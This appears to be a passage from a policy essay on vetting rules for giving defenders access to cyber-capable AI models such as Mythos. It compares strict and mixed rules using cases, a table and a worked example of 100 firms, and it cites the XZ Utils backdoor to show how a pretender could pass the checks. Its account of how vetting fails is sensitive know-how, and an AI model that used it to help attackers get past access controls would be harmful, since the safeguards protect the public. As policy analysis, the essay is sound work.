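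Under the strict rule, the maintainer can never get access, because she has no organization to certify. Under the mixed rule, she shows a government ID and proves that she controls the project by adding a line that the AI developer chooses to its official code. The developer then gives her defensive access in a hosted workspace that contains only her library. She can confirm that a flaw is real, but can't build attack tools for other targets. Anthropic similarly limits individual maintainers to Defense Access.

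Control of a project does not prove good intentions. In 2024 a programmer discovered a backdoor in XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool. Someone calling himself Jia Tan had hidden it there after spending more than two years earning the trust of the tool's volunteer maintainer. He would have passed the test of adding a line of code to prove control. An ID check might have stopped him, but it would also turn away honest maintainers who work under pseudonyms, the people the mixed rule is most likely to refuse wrongly.

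| Applicant | Strict rule | Mixed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Bank with two weak accounts | Admitted too early | Admitted after a repair |
| Honest six-person firm | Wrongly refused | Admitted for six months |
| Criminal front posing as such a firm | Usually refused | Sometimes wrongly admitted |
| Honest maintainer | Wrongly refused | Admitted for defensive work |
| Honest maintainer who won't show ID | Wrongly refused | Wrongly refused |

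Suppose 100 small testing firms apply and three are fronts. Ten of the 97 honest firms have certificates. The strict rule admits only those ten, while the mixed rule admits 90 honest firms and one front. The strict rule therefore keeps out one more front but refuses 80 more honest firms, so it is better only if that front would do more harm than the 80 firms would do good.

### What refusing defenders costs

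Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders so that they could find and fix flaws before similar models became generally available or reached attackers. On this argument, early access is the most valuable. If attackers get a comparable model after nine months, a firm admitted in two weeks has a head start of more than eight months, but a firm that first has to spend ten and a half months getting a SOC 2 report would get access after the attackers.

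In *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026), OpenAI argues that advanced capabilities should be widely available to defenders, with access growing as trust and safeguards do. Its reason is that smaller teams also protect systems people rely on, and may have nobody on duty when a flaw becomes public on a Friday night. The 17 companies it listed as participants in April don't fit this description very well. Eight were banks or other large financial companies, and most of the rest were technology and security vendors. OpenAI also committed $10 million in credits for its models, starting with four specialist security companies.

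The most direct reply is that every additional early user makes a leak more likely. The Federation of American Scientists memo acknowledges this but still calls for extending access to defenders of critical infrastructure who would otherwise lack comparable tools. Giving 50 organizations a head start does little for the public if the flaws are in software that someone else maintains.

Another reply is that refused defenders can still use the public models, and some can use products that run a stronger model in the background. Since August, for example, Anthropic's Claude Security has used Mythos 5 to scan a customer's own code and suggest fixes. This is a good answer for many hospitals and banks, but a poor one for a penetration tester, who needs to carry out the attack. It is also a poor answer for the unpaid maintainer, because Claude Security was available only to Enterprise plan customers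 when Anthropic announced the change. She might benefit indirectly from Anthropic's $35 million fund for open-source security, which goes to organizations that help maintainers.

Defenders sometimes argue that refusals are pointless because attackers will use another model. This argument favors admission mainly when attackers can use alternatives that defenders can't, such as a stolen account or a model that a bank's lawyers won't approve. If both can use the other model and it is nearly as good, refusing a criminal front prevents little harm, but an honest firm also loses little by being refused. If the other model is much worse, admitting a criminal front and refusing an honest firm both do more harm.

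Applicants also differ in how much good they could do, by much more than a reviewer could tell from their paperwork. The bank's red team protects the bank and its customers when it finds a flaw in the bank's own website. A fix the maintainer makes to her library protects every company that installs the update, which may well include the bank.
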